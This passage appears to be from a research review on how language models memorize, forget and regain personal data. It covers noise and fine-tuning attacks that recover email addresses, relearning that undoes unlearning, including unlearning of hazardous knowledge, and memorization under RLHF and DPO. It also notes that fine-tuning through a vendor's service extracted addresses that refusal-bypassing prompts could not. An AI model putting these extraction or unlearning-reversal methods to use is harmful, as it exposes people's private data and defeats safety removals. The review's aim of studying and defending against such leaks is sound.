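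One such string was a disclaimer on a personal website. At step 10,000, Pythia 1B continued it correctly up to the advice to check claims with the manufacturer or provider, then started writing about a friend who was a teacher. At step 15,000, it reproduced a few more words and named the right website, but then added that the site had no connection with the Coca-Cola Company.

The average edit distance showed no clear trend between steps 10,000 and 43,000 for Pythia, or over a long stretch of Amber's training, although the researchers had expected memorized strings to fade. Distances for individual strings rose and fell, and strings became memorized about as often as they were forgotten. A statistical test ruled out a random walk for both models. In a random walk, each stretch of training would have moved a string's distance randomly up or down from wherever it stood, and the variation would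 have grown steadily with time, which it did not.

The weights themselves moved much like a random walk. The measured distance between the model's weights was 0.0044 for checkpoints 1,000 steps apart and about 0.012, or 2.7 times as far, for checkpoints 9,000 steps apart. A random walk would give a factor of 3, the square root of 9, while steady movement in one direction would give 9. Duan and colleagues conclude that some restoring process keeps a memorized string stable while the weights drift, but they leave the mechanism to further work.

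The statistical test alone does not establish this. An edit distance cannot exceed 64, so its variation cannot grow forever. Most of the strings were also far from memorized at both the first two checkpoints, so the steady average mainly describes text the model had never memorized.

### Bringing strings out with random noise

If ordinary training acts like random noise on a memorized string, adding random noise to the model's weights should have the same effect. Duan and colleagues selected strings whose edit distance was above 50 at step 10,000 but fell below 10 within the next 10,000 steps. They made 200 copies of the step-10,000 model, added a small random amount to every weight in each copy, and recorded the lowest distance any copy reached.

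The noise made the model output many of these strings without further training. The resulting distances closely matched those of the real model at step 19,000. Adding noise to the step-19,000 model had little further effect.

Two hundred attempts give any string more chances to appear, so as controls, the researchers also made 200 attempts to recover strings that the model had trained on but not memorized during the period, and strings that it had not yet trained on. The noise recovered neither kind, and the distances were similar for both. Random changes to a billion weights therefore do not produce arbitrary text, and something already in the model must make the latent strings more likely to appear.

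The researchers selected the latent strings because the model later reproduced them, but did not select the unseen control strings this way. This leaves a gap, because a model can reproduce some predictable text without having trained on it. A better control would use unseen strings that the model also came to reproduce.

The researchers also sampled 200 continuations from the unchanged model at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is), but this did not reliably recover the latent strings. One likely reason is that sampling has to produce the correct token at every step. If a model gives each of 64 correct tokens a probability of 0.8, it produces the whole string about once in 1.6 million attempts. A change to the weights, by contrast, can make many of the correct tokens the most likely ones at once.

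Sampling may not fail in the same way for personal data, which is usually much shorter. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.8, it would generate a ten-token email address about once in nine attempts. In the email experiment, sampling extracted far more addresses than greedy decoding. A long passage can be far too improbable to sample and still show clear signs of memorization. Cooper and colleagues found that when Llama 3.1 70B gave a 50-token book passage a probability of only about 10⁻²⁷, that could still be higher than predictability would explain.

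Duan and colleagues propose a simpler way to find latent strings, by calculating the model's loss on each training string. A developer with the training data can do this in one pass per string, without altering any weights. The latent strings had much lower loss than either kind of control. However, they show only that the groups differ and give no error rates for individual strings. In Noor and colleagues' audit, loss only weakly predicted which secrets could be extracted, so a single loss cutoff would probably miss some strings and flag many harmless ones.

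### One threshold and two ways to cross it

The two explanations are compatible. Under greedy decoding, a model outputs a string only if every correct token is the most likely one at its position. Take the weakest position in the string, and let m be the log-probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest rival. The string is extractable if m is above zero. Further training changes the margin to

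m + b + e,

where b is the push from overlapping text and e is the random effect of everything else. If e follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the string surfaces with probability Φ((m + b)/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

Suppose that s = 1 and an address has a margin of −1.5. It surfaces 31% of the time with a push of b = 1 from overlapping text and 7% of the time without it. An address with a margin of −4 surfaces about 0.1% of the time with the push and 0.003% without it. The 31% and 7% figures resemble the email results, in which fresh text from the same dataset brought out addresses in 36% of trials and 6% of addresses survived the removal of overlapping text. Other numbers would also fit, so the example shows only that one mechanism could produce both results.

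The same example fits the noise experiment. With 200 random attempts and no overlapping text, the address at −1.5 is almost certain to surface at least once, while the address at −4 has about a 0.6% chance. Keeping the best of 200 attempts overstates the practical risk, because an address at −2 would surface in 2% of ordinary training runs but almost certainly in at least one of 200 perturbed models.

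Independent evidence indicates that many strings lie very close to this threshold. When Eichin and colleagues retested Pythia sequences that an earlier study had listed as memorized, 10% to 20% failed the exact-match test. The weights were the same and only a small fraction of tokens differed, so the researchers attribute the failures to tiny numerical differences between computers and software. If rounding errors can make a string fail the test, a few hundred updates on unrelated text can too. Similarly, in retraining experiments by Borkar and colleagues, addresses that surfaced later already had unusually low perplexity in the original model.

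### What each explanation predicts when overlap is removed

If overlap were the only cause, removing the overlapping text should prevent nearly all assisted addresses from being extracted, while removing the same amount of unrelated text should prevent almost none.

If random drift were the only cause, it would not matter which text a developer removed. Any change to the data would slightly alter how the weights change during training, so many of the original addresses would not become extractable, and about as many others near the threshold would become extractable instead. A researcher who checked only the original addresses would see most of them disappear and could wrongly conclude that the filter had worked.

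If overlap and drift both contribute, removing overlapping text should stop more of the original addresses than removing unrelated text, and the total should fall without reaching zero. Overlap alone can't easily explain the 10 surviving addresses unless the filter missed some relevant text. The filter looked for names, so it did miss text that shared only a domain. If the rate from the four-address trials is even roughly right, the loss of the other 167 is hard to attribute to drift alone. Borkar and colleagues do not report how many new addresses surfaced after the filtering, which would have been the most useful number for distinguishing these cases.

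The noise experiment shows that a string can surface without any overlapping text, because adding noise involves no text. The strings that returned during Pythia's actual training are less clear evidence. Duan and colleagues describe them as returning without further exposure, but their filter removed only matches of 30 tokens or more. Another of their examples is an automatic message from an Ubuntu help channel that directs Spanish speakers to a different channel. At later checkpoints, the model produced a differently worded version, which it had probably learned from other chat logs. Shorter overlaps may therefore have helped keep some of these "single-exposure" strings in memory.

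### Stable memories and fading canaries

The steady averages in this study seem to contradict Jagielski and colleagues, whose canaries faded to chance level within 10,000 steps. Some of the difference comes from the kind of string tested. The language-model canaries were random tokens, which share almost no n-grams with later text, so ordinary training would not reinforce them. Complex natural text still contains common phrases that later training could reinforce. The canaries had also barely been memorized to begin with, whereas the model could later reproduce almost perfectly the strings that Duan and colleagues tested with noise.

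Exposure and edit distance also differ in how quickly they respond to forgetting. Exposure falls as soon as other candidates become more likely than the secret. Edit distance under greedy decoding does not change when the probability of a correct token drops from 0.9 to 0.6, because that token is still the most likely. A memory can therefore weaken for a long time before its edit distance changes.

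A second difference in measurement, the use of a control model, may matter more. Jagielski and colleagues compared a model that had trained on the planted records with one that had not. Banaei and colleagues also subtracted a control model's results, and found that most of the early documents' gain in probability faded. Duan and colleagues had no such control. Pythia was still learning to predict text in general between steps 10,000 and 43,000, which should have reduced edit distances for all strings. This improvement could have offset forgetting and kept the average flat.

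Their measurements also began late. They selected strings from early in training but tested no checkpoint before step 10,000, to avoid the irregular first phase of training. The model could have largely forgotten some strings by then. *LLM360* (2023), the report that introduced the study's second model, Amber, recorded an early decline. It grouped the training data by when the model had trained on it and measured memorization at successive checkpoints. The model had memorized the most recent data much more than older data. Each group's score dropped a little with further training and then rose again. That rise could come from restored memories, better general prediction, or text that recurred later in the data.

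The results are consistent if most strings fade and a few persist. Eichin and colleagues found that updates from other data hardly affected rare memorized sequences, which would explain how a few could survive. These would barely change an average over thousands of documents.

This suggests that whether personal data becomes extractable later depends partly on its type. A random record number resembles a canary, because later text is unlikely to contain parts of it. An email address made from a common name and a company's domain will overlap with later text many times, so it should be more likely to become extractable. Borkar and colleagues tested only email addresses, and they name card numbers and postal addresses as types to examine next.

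### Better memory or a better guess

Overlapping text may help a model guess an address it does not remember. After training on several passages about people called McCarthy, a model is more likely to write "mccarthy" in any address, including one it never trained on. A lucky match would count as assisted memorization.

All three experiments on the email addresses are consistent with this reading. New text containing the right names would sometimes let the model guess an address, removing those names would prevent the guess, and a classifier that counts names and domains would predict which guesses succeed. The heavy weight on recent 2-grams also fits, because a recent name is more likely to influence what the model writes.

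The canary results do not rule it out either. When Shilov and colleagues left a canary out of the training data, they also left out its altered copies. Their comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of a stronger memory of the original from what the model could have assembled from the altered copies alone.

Models can assemble some text in this way. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports cases in which a model completed a passage word for word although that exact passage was not in its training data. Boilerplate is a likely example. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) searched for passages that OLMo 2 1B could complete exactly, in order to repeat one of these experiments, and many of the passages it found were software licences and similar standard text.

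Eichin and colleagues found similar evidence in Pythia 1B. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, the model's loss was already lower on rare sequences that the final model had memorized than on comparable unmemorized ones. If copies are spread evenly through the data, a sequence with at most five copies has no more than about a 5% chance of appearing that early, so most of these sequences must have been easier to predict before the model had trained on them. The sample was small, but the result suggests that training on other text brings some "memorized" strings a good part of the way to the threshold.

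An experiment with four groups could distinguish memory from guessing. Researchers would train two otherwise identical models, only one of which sees a set of addresses. They would then continue training one copy of each model on text that overlaps with the addresses and another copy on unrelated text. The overlapping text should raise extraction much more in the model trained on the addresses if it brings back memorized data, but about equally in both models if it only helps them guess.

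If the model infers a person's data from overlapping text, deleting that person's own record will not prevent this, but removing the overlapping text might.

### From fine-tuning data to pre-training data

Borkar and colleagues go further and state that ordinary fine-tuning can make personal data from pre-training extractable. This would be a serious problem, because a company that fine-tunes an open model usually has no access to the pre-training data and cannot check whether it overlaps with the fine-tuning data. Borkar and colleagues recommend that privacy tests cover data from every stage of a model's training.

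They did not test this claim. They inserted all the addresses during fine-tuning and then looked for ones from earlier in the same run. Moving from pre-training to fine-tuning involves a much longer gap between a record and the later text, a different kind of data and a new learning-rate schedule. A record from the middle of pre-training may have had hundreds of thousands of updates to fade, while an address in the email experiment had a few thousand at most.

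The noise experiment gives the claim some support because it revealed latent strings in models partway through pre-training. However, Duan and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and their later checkpoints came from the same pre-training run. Together, the two studies make it plausible that fine-tuning on ordinary company data could make a stranger's address from the pre-training data extractable, but neither estimates how often this happens. Most of the direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately fine-tune a model to recover such data.

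## When a further round of fine-tuning restores lost data

An attacker who can fine-tune a model can deliberately try to extract addresses by training it on some people's names and addresses and then asking it for other people's. Anyone can fine-tune an open model, and some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed ones. Researchers have tested this attack on models that had learned a set of addresses and then largely stopped producing them. As in the earlier experiments, a correct answer may mean that fine-tuning restored the memorized address, or only that it made the model better at guessing.

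### How training on one pair can affect another

Suppose a model learned the email addresses of Alice and Bob, then trained on encyclopedia articles until it could no longer produce either. Training it again on Alice's name and address changes weights that it also uses to predict Bob's address, so his address can become more probable even though the new data never mentions him.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, give a condition for this. Let g_A be the gradient of the loss on Alice's pair and g_B the gradient of the loss on Bob's. A training step on Alice's pair with learning rate η moves the weights by −ηg_A, and afterwards

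loss on Bob's pair ≤ previous loss − η⟨g_A, g_B⟩ + (βη²/2)‖g_A‖².

To get the inner product ⟨g_A, g_B⟩, multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the results. It is positive when both pairs call for broadly similar changes to the weights. The last term is a penalty for the size of the step. Bob's gradient changes as the weights move, at a rate of at most β, so a long step may overshoot. Bob's loss is certain to fall if the inner product is positive and large enough to outweigh the penalty:

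⟨g_A, g_B⟩ > (βη/2)‖g_A‖².

For example, let the inner product be 0.5, the squared length of g_A be 1, and β be 10. With η = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.25, so Bob's loss falls. With η = 0.2, it is 1, and the loss might rise.

Training on two people's name-address pairs can change the model in similar ways even if the names and addresses don't overlap, because part of each gradient comes from the general task of answering a name with an address and the rest comes from the individual record. Li and colleagues prove that the expected inner product of the two gradients is positive if agreement in the shared part outweighs any conflict in the rest.

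A lower loss does not guarantee that the model will output Bob's address. In one of the paper's examples, the probability of the correct token rises from 0.40 to 0.41 while that of an incorrect token rises from 0.35 to 0.45, so greedy decoding switches to the incorrect token. The inequality also holds for a model that never trained on Bob's address, in which case a lower loss would only mean that the model guesses better.

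### Early results from GPT-2 and GPT-3.5

In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) tried the attack on GPT-2. They trained the models on collections of personal data, then on Wikipedia text until the models produced almost none of the personal data, and finally on 30 real pairs from the original collection. The table shows how much of the remaining data GPT-2 XL then produced.

| Data | Before the last step | After |
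|---|---|---|
| All Enron email addresses | 0.11% | 35.19% |
| Addresses outside Enron's own domain | 0.19% | 3.71% |
| Places linked to people in human rights judgments | 0.22% | 6.16% |
| Social security numbers linked to usernames | 0.06% | 2.08% |

Recovery was far lower for addresses outside the company, which are harder to guess from a name. Fine-tuning also changed the models' guesses: when every address in the fine-tuning data ended in yahoo.com, so did nearly 90% of the addresses the models produced. The social security numbers are better evidence of memory, because nobody can work out such a number from a username. The models produced about 34 of 1,618, although a number that recurs in the data could account for some accidental matches.

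Chen and colleagues also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 on ten Enron pairs. The model then gave the correct address for 699 of 1,000 other people. Without fine-tuning, prompts designed to get around the model's refusals recovered none of the addresses. OpenAI had not disclosed its training data, so the researchers relied on earlier work suggesting that it included the Enron emails.

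The researchers had no version of GPT-3.5 that had never trained on the Enron emails, so they could not measure how many of the 699 addresses were guesses. Their result for Llama 2 7B offers a rough comparison, because they suspect that Meta left the Enron emails out of that model's training data. After fine-tuning on 100 pairs, Llama 2 answered almost every question with an address, but none was correct. If Enron's address format were enough to explain the GPT-3.5 result, Llama 2 should have guessed at least a few addresses correctly. But the two models and fine-tuning services differed in many ways, and Llama 2 may have failed to learn the format.

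To find out what survived the Wikipedia training, Chen and colleagues compared GPT-2 Small's internal representations, the numbers each layer computes from its input, before and after that training. The representations of the name-and-address pairs stayed similar in most layers but moved away in the last one. Fine-tuning on 0.1% of the pairs brought the representations of other pairs almost all the way back to their earlier state. Fine-tuning on real pairs from the training data had a stronger effect than fine-tuning on unseen pairs or random strings.

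This suggests that much of the forgetting happened near the output. However, the measure compares how a model processes a whole batch of pairs, so it does not show that the model still linked each name to the right address.

### Recovery without real records

The Janus attack requires some genuine records. Li and colleagues removed this requirement by training each model on its own guesses.

The researchers first trained six models on 3,000 Enron name-and-address pairs, then on Wikipedia text, which made the addresses harder to extract. They had each model generate candidate addresses, selected those to which it assigned the highest probability, without using the correct answers, and trained a small adapter on them. For comparison, they trained other adapters on randomly selected candidates and, for five of the models, on real pairs. The table shows how many of 100 target addresses each model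 produced. The adapter results are averages over three runs.

| Model | Before | Random guesses | Most probable guesses | Real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 23 | 39.0 | 40.3 | 46.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 42 | 53.0 | 63.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | 55 | 60.0 | 72.0 | 77.0 |
| OPT 1.3B | 21 | 23.3 | 30.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52 | 57.3 | 58.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 40 | 50.3 | 53.3 | No matched run |

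Training on the most probable guesses recovered 6 to 21 more addresses per model. Training on random guesses produced much of the same gain in most models. In theory, training a model on a fair sample of its own outputs should leave it unchanged on average, because the expected gradient is zero. Selecting some outputs and discarding others makes the expected gradient nonzero, so the updates push the model in a particular direction.

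Some of the guesses in the main experiment were correct target addresses, so part of the gain could have come from training on the answers. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on two models, using invented names that appeared nowhere in the original data. None of the 1,500 guesses checked for each model matched a target address, but recovery still rose from 42% to 57.3% in GPT-2 Medium and from 55% to 69.0% in GPT-2 Large.

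### A model that never saw the targets

These gains could still reflect better guessing, because Li and colleagues created the names by splitting up the email addresses, so that alice.smith became Alice Smith. The prompt therefore contains nearly everything before the @ sign. Cues of this kind explained most of the hits in the study by Luo and colleagues.

As a control, the researchers trained a second GPT-2 Medium in the same way but left out the 100 target pairs. They then added the adapters from the main experiment to this model without further training, so both models received the same updates.

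| GPT-2 Medium | Before | With random-guess adapters | With selected-guess adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had trained on the targets | 42% | 53% | 63% |
| Had never trained on them | 13% | 13% | 13% |

The unexposed model could guess 13 addresses from the names and the usual formats. The updates did not increase that number, but they raised recovery by 21 percentage points in the model that had trained on the targets. This is the best evidence that further fine-tuning can restore access to personal data a model learned earlier, because the Janus experiments had no unexposed model as a control.

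The control is weak because each adapter adjusts a particular set of weights, and these adapters were built for the exposed model. They may have had little effect on the unexposed one. The unexposed model's recovery rate was exactly 13% in all six runs, even though any correct addresses among the training guesses should have raised it a little. Training new adapters on the unexposed model would show whether poor transfer was the reason. The researchers also ran this control on only one of the six models.

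Their gradient measurements support part of the explanation. They calculated the cosine similarity between each set's gradient and the targets' gradient, which is the inner product rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The similarity was 0.805 for real pairs, 0.633 for guesses chosen by an earlier selection method, and 0.029 for random guesses. But random guesses still raised recovery from 42% to 53%, so alignment at the start of training cannot explain the whole effect. The gradients may become better aligned as training continues.

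### Random pairings and other limits

Further fine-tuning recovered almost none of the lost addresses when they could not be guessed from the names. Li and colleagues paired invented names with addresses that began with 12 random characters. GPT-2 Medium learned 95% of the addresses but recalled only 1% after training on Wikipedia. The attack, which trains the model on its own guesses, left recall at 1.0%, and an earlier version with three rounds of training reached only 2.0%.

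A likely reason is the amount of information the model has to retain. If a name and company leave eight plausible addresses, the model needs only three bits to pick the right one. A faint trace in memory could supply that much, but not the roughly 56 bits needed to reproduce twelve random letters.

Real addresses outside Enron's domain gave a similar result. In the three-round version, recovery rose from 46.0% to 46.7% when the model trained on its own guesses, and to 80.7% when it trained on real pairs. An attacker with genuine records may recover much more than one without them. Li and colleagues do not report how an unexposed model performs after the same training on real pairs, so some of the increase may come from better guessing.

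They also tested unlearning, further training meant to remove the influence of chosen records without retraining the model from scratch. They used negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the records as bad answers and lowers their probability. After moderate unlearning, GPT-2 Medium still produced 71.0% of the target addresses, and the attack raised this only to 71.3%. After stronger unlearning, the figure was 32.0% both before and after the attack.

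### When ordinary fine-tuning undoes unlearning

Other experiments show that fine-tuning can reverse unlearning almost completely. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used NPO to remove BBC news articles from a Llama 2 7B model. The model's verbatim memorization score fell from 58.40 to 2.53. They then fine-tuned the model on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about which person or thing a pronoun refers to. The score rose to 57.27, even though the puzzles are unrelated to the news articles.

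Several differences could explain why the addresses in GPT-2 Medium did not return in the same way. Wang and colleagues trained until accuracy on the new task levelled off, while Li and colleagues made one brief update to a small adapter. The Llama model is about 20 times larger, and its data was news text instead of short addresses. Li and colleagues also trained the model on its own guesses, which may be less useful once unlearning has pushed it away from the correct addresses.

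Unlearning removed nearly all measured memorization of the news articles, but GPT-2 Medium still produced far more email addresses than the 13 that a model never trained on them could guess. Because Li and colleagues did not try longer fine-tuning on ordinary data, their result is weak evidence that unlearning protects email addresses.

Wang and colleagues also used NPO to remove hazardous biological and computer security knowledge from another 7-billion-weight model and examined how the weights moved. Unlearning moved them in almost the opposite direction to ordinary fine-tuning of the original model (cosine similarity −0.92). Fine-tuning after unlearning then moved them partly back (cosine similarity −0.41 with the unlearning direction). Fine-tuning on an unrelated task can therefore restore data because it happens to reverse some of the weight changes made by unlearning.

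Their remedy adds a penalty during unlearning that makes the model less sensitive to fine-tuning on one unrelated dataset of maths problems. With this penalty, the news score stayed at or near zero after fine-tuning on each of six tasks. The penalty gave less protection when they retrained the model on some of the hazardous material it was supposed to forget. The share of test questions the model answered wrongly fell from 68% to 54%. Without the penalty, it fell from 68% to 36%, the same as before unlearning.

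*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studies unlearning in models of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. It gives each unlearned model and a model retrained without the deleted facts the same fine-tuning, then compares them. The retrained model is a control, much like the unexposed model in *Sleeping Secrets*.

### Similar topics or similar sentences

A company that has used unlearning to remove someone's data from a model might try to keep related topics out of later training data. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, supports this approach, since training on harmless text restored more of the deleted data when the two overlapped more.

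In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that the form of the sentences matters more than their topic. They point out that the datasets in *BLUR* differed in size, so some models received more updates than others. When they gave every dataset the same number of updates and took the best result from any step, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, meaningless Latin filler text restored about as much as descriptions of Harry Potter did.

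The researchers then tested topic and form separately, using questions and answers about invented authors. After making a Llama 2 7B model unlearn ten of the authors, they tried to restore the authors' full names with two datasets. One contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the names of different authors, in the same form as the deleted questions. In one comparison, the questions about the same authors restored no names, even though many of the answers contained those names. The questions about different authors restored names after only a few updates, and their gradients were much closer to those of the deleted data.

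Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had suppressed the standard wording of the answers more than the names. Once further training restored the wording, the names came back too. When the researchers rephrased the deleted questions in many different ways before unlearning, the names themselves became less probable, and after enough unlearning, training on questions of the same form no longer restored them.

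In *Sleeping Secrets*, recovery from GPT-2 Medium also depended on the wording of the question used to generate guesses. Most English rewordings preserved nearly all of the gain, but a Chinese version left recovery at 41.7%, about where it started. Screening new data for a person's name may therefore miss the text most likely to restore their details.

The full names of invented authors are hard to guess, so their return after unlearning shows that fairly arbitrary pairings can be restored. The random email addresses did not return after Wikipedia training, perhaps because that training had worn away the individual pairings, whereas unlearning had mainly stopped the model from expressing the names. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a similar mathematical account, in which unlearning changes a model's outputs but leaves underlying knowledge that training on related text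 can strengthen. The theory covers knowledge acquired in fine-tuning, but not in pre-training.

### Restoring text from pre-training

The clearest evidence that fine-tuning can bring out pre-training data comes from books. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on books by other authors. On average, the models reproduced 48.5% of the words in a book. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 7.4% on the wider set of test books. This measure counts any run of at least five matching words across many attempts, and about three-quarters of the matched words were in runs of fewer than ten. But the longest passages exceeded 460 words, which is too long to match by chance.

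Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well, while machine-written stories restored very little. The models had almost certainly trained on Woolf's novels during pre-training, but not on those stories. Liu and colleagues conclude that training again on part of the pre-training data reactivates memories of other parts.

How far this applies to personal data is uncertain. Popular books probably occur many times in pre-training data, while a private email address may occur once. The models may also have retained the books throughout. Liu and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, before its developer trained it to follow instructions, reproduced large parts of them. The instruction-tuned version reproduced very little until the researchers fine-tuned it further.

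## What preference training, reinforcement learning and distillation do to earlier memorization

After fine-tuning a model on its own records, a company may train it further to follow instructions, write answers people prefer, or solve problems whose answers can be checked. It may also use the model to train a smaller one. These stages usually don't involve the original records, so any change to a memorized phone number is a side effect. The table shows what each stage trains a model to do and how it could introduce personal data.

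| Stage | Effect on the model's probabilities | How personal data could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Raises every token of a written answer | The examples contain it |
| Direct preference learning | Raises a preferred answer relative to a rejected one | Either answer contains it |
| Reinforcement learning | Raises or lowers the model's own outputs according to a score | The model writes it and scores well |
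| Soft distillation | Moves the smaller model's probabilities towards the larger model's | The larger model gives it high probability |
| Hard distillation | Raises every token of the larger model's output | The larger model writes it out |

### Instruction tuning after training on emails

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers. It can overwrite an address the model memorized earlier only by accident, as any other later training can. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, 2026) tested this on LLaDA-8B. A diffusion language model like LLaDA starts with masked positions and fills them in over several steps, in any order, so a tester can show it the text on both sides of a missing address.

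After five epochs of fine-tuning on 10,000 Enron messages, LLaDA restored 40.5% of email addresses exactly when only the addresses were masked, compared with 1.4% for the original LLaDA. When much more of each passage was masked, the fine-tuned model recovered 1.95% of the addresses when given the start of the passage and 6.33% when given both ends.

Wang and Asokan next trained the model on Tulu 3, a public set of instructions and answers, and repeated the harder test with the visible text in four different positions. Most of the data that had been extractable remained so. Recovery of email addresses fell in all four versions, while recovery of phone numbers stayed about the same or rose slightly in three. They suggest that instruction tuning partly overwrites email addresses because they resemble ordinary language, but does not overwrite unusual number strings. The slight rises may be chance,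 since phone-number recovery had already varied widely between training runs (1.75% plus or minus 1.28 points when the model was given the start of the passage). They did not test preference training.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. Developers fine-tune a model, train a separate reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, and then train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The last step usually includes a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. Training maximizes

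average score − α × KL(new model, starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over answers written by the new model. It is zero if the new and starting models are identical. The coefficient α sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

If training reached the exact maximum, the odds between any two answers A and B to the same prompt would be

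new odds of A over B = starting odds × e^((score of A − score of B)/α).

Suppose the reward model scores a memorized answer 0.1 lower than a rival. The memorized answer's odds against the rival fall to 82% of their starting value with α = 0.5, to 37% with α = 0.1, and to about two billionths with α = 0.005. The model therefore keeps a memorized answer despite a slightly lower score if the penalty is strong, but the same small difference can displace the answer if the penalty is weak. Actual training stops well short of this maximum.

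Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) provide the historical baseline in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*. They fine-tuned Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights, on synthetic Python programs, then applied reinforcement learning with other code. They counted an example as memorized if the model's greedy output was within a normalized edit distance of 0.1 of the original and the output of a control model not trained on that example was not close to the original.

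The fine-tuned model had memorized 319 code examples. After reinforcement learning, 43% to 47% of these were still memorized, depending on α. The abstract says that memorized examples remain so "in the majority of cases", but by this threshold slightly more than half were lost. Some of those may have missed the threshold only narrowly, because an output that moves from a distance of 0.10 to 0.11 no longer counts as memorized.

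The second test used 100 file paths that looked like personal data, such as one containing a folder named after an invented person. Each path appeared in about 15 programs. The fine-tuned model reproduced the paths in 54.8% of its completions.

| Penalty coefficient α | Paths reproduced after reinforcement learning | Share of the original rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 46.8% | 85% |
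| 0.005 | 12.6% | 23% |

The penalty therefore had a large effect on the paths, although a hundredfold change in α had hardly affected how many code examples stayed memorized. Pappu and colleagues do not explain the difference. As with the email addresses, the model may have reproduced different paths even where the total did not change.

### Data that reaches the model only as a score

Companies often collect the data for a reward model from their users, so it can be more sensitive than the fine-tuning data. Pappu and colleagues tested whether such data can pass through the reward model into the final model. They trained a reward model on the synthetic programs, then used it to train a language model that had not been fine-tuned on them. During reinforcement learning, they used the openings of the programs as prompts but left out the text to be completed.

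The final model memorized 0.9% of the code examples, compared with 17.6% for a model fine-tuned on them directly. It reproduced none of the personal-looking paths, while the directly fine-tuned model reproduced them in 50% of completions. The reward model had learned its data, because it scored programs with those paths high and the other programs low.

The model receives a single score for each whole answer, and only for answers it has written itself. It therefore can't be rewarded for writing the name of a particular invented person's folder until it happens to write that name.

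Weakening the penalty to α = 0.005 did not make the model memorize the data either. The model instead learned to write only "#", the sign that opens a comment in Python. The researchers had labelled all the code examples as good, and 40% to 50% of the lines in them were comments, so the reward model had probably learned to favour comments in general. The researchers still found no memorization when they trained the reward model only on the path data.

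Prompts could be memorized more directly, because the model receives them as input during reinforcement learning. Even so, fewer than 0.5% were memorized after 70 epochs with the weakest penalty, and fewer than 1% in tests with larger models and other datasets. A tenfold higher learning rate nearly doubled memorization.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that a model can nevertheless reproduce some of these prompts. They studied Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on public maths questions. They gave it only the standard text that comes before a user's question and sampled 100,000 outputs, some of which contained training questions word for word. Many training questions became more probable during reinforcement learning, some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, which is still only one success in 100,000 attempts.

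Barbero and colleagues could not explain the increase, since reinforcement learning does not directly train a model to write the prompts it is given. They also argue that exact matching undercounts memorization at least tenfold, because it misses questions that differ only slightly in wording or numbers. That correction does not apply to personal data, because a phone number with different digits belongs to someone else.

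### Learning directly from preferred answers

Direct preference learning skips the reward model and trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

−log σ(β × (gain of preferred answer − gain of rejected answer)).

An answer's gain is the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the starting model, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Every token of both answers affects the weights, so personal data in the preferred answer can become more probable and personal data in the rejected one less probable. The update weakens towards zero as the preferred answer's gain moves further above the rejected answer's, and a smaller β lets this gap grow larger before the update weakens.

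Pappu and colleagues tested a related method, identity preference optimization (IPO), on the same programs. Gemma 2B memorized 18.2% of the code examples and Gemma 7B memorized 19.5%. These rates are close to those for direct fine-tuning and about 20 times the rate for data used only in the reward model. They conclude that RLHF is safer for sensitive preference data.

The evidence is weaker for the file paths, where both Gemma models memorized only 0.6% of the examples, compared with 0% through the reward model. The IPO experiments also started from different models than the RLHF experiments, so the method may not explain the whole difference in the code results.

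### Training a model to avoid names

Developers can also use DPO to reduce leaks, by making text with personal data the rejected answer. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* did this after fine-tuning on the Munich hospital's discharge summaries. In each of its 5,636 pairs, the preferred answer was a 20-token passage with its personal data masked, and the rejected answer was the same passage unmasked. The model also received a general instruction to withhold all personal data.

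They compared this with UnDial, an unlearning method that trains a model on an altered copy of its own predictions in which the tokens to be forgotten are less likely. They applied it to 6,000 names, none of which they used in the extraction tests, so it could help in those tests only if its effect spread to other names.

The table shows how many names each model produced. In the first three tests, a name counts only if it is the correct one for the record. The third test gives the model the name's first letter. In the last test, any name from the dataset counts, including names from other records.

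| Model | Greedy | 32 samples | Greedy, first letter given | Any name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, original | 1 | 82 | 25 | 1,940 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 71 | 91 | 1,604 |
| Then UnDial | 1 | 43 | 31 | 1,587 |
| Then DPO | 1 | 42 | 31 | 1,163 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 13 | 478 | 83 | 1,781 |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | 226 | 48 | 5,469 |
| Then UnDial | 11 | 202 | 51 | 1,195 |
| Then DPO | 0 | 14 | 3 | 18 |

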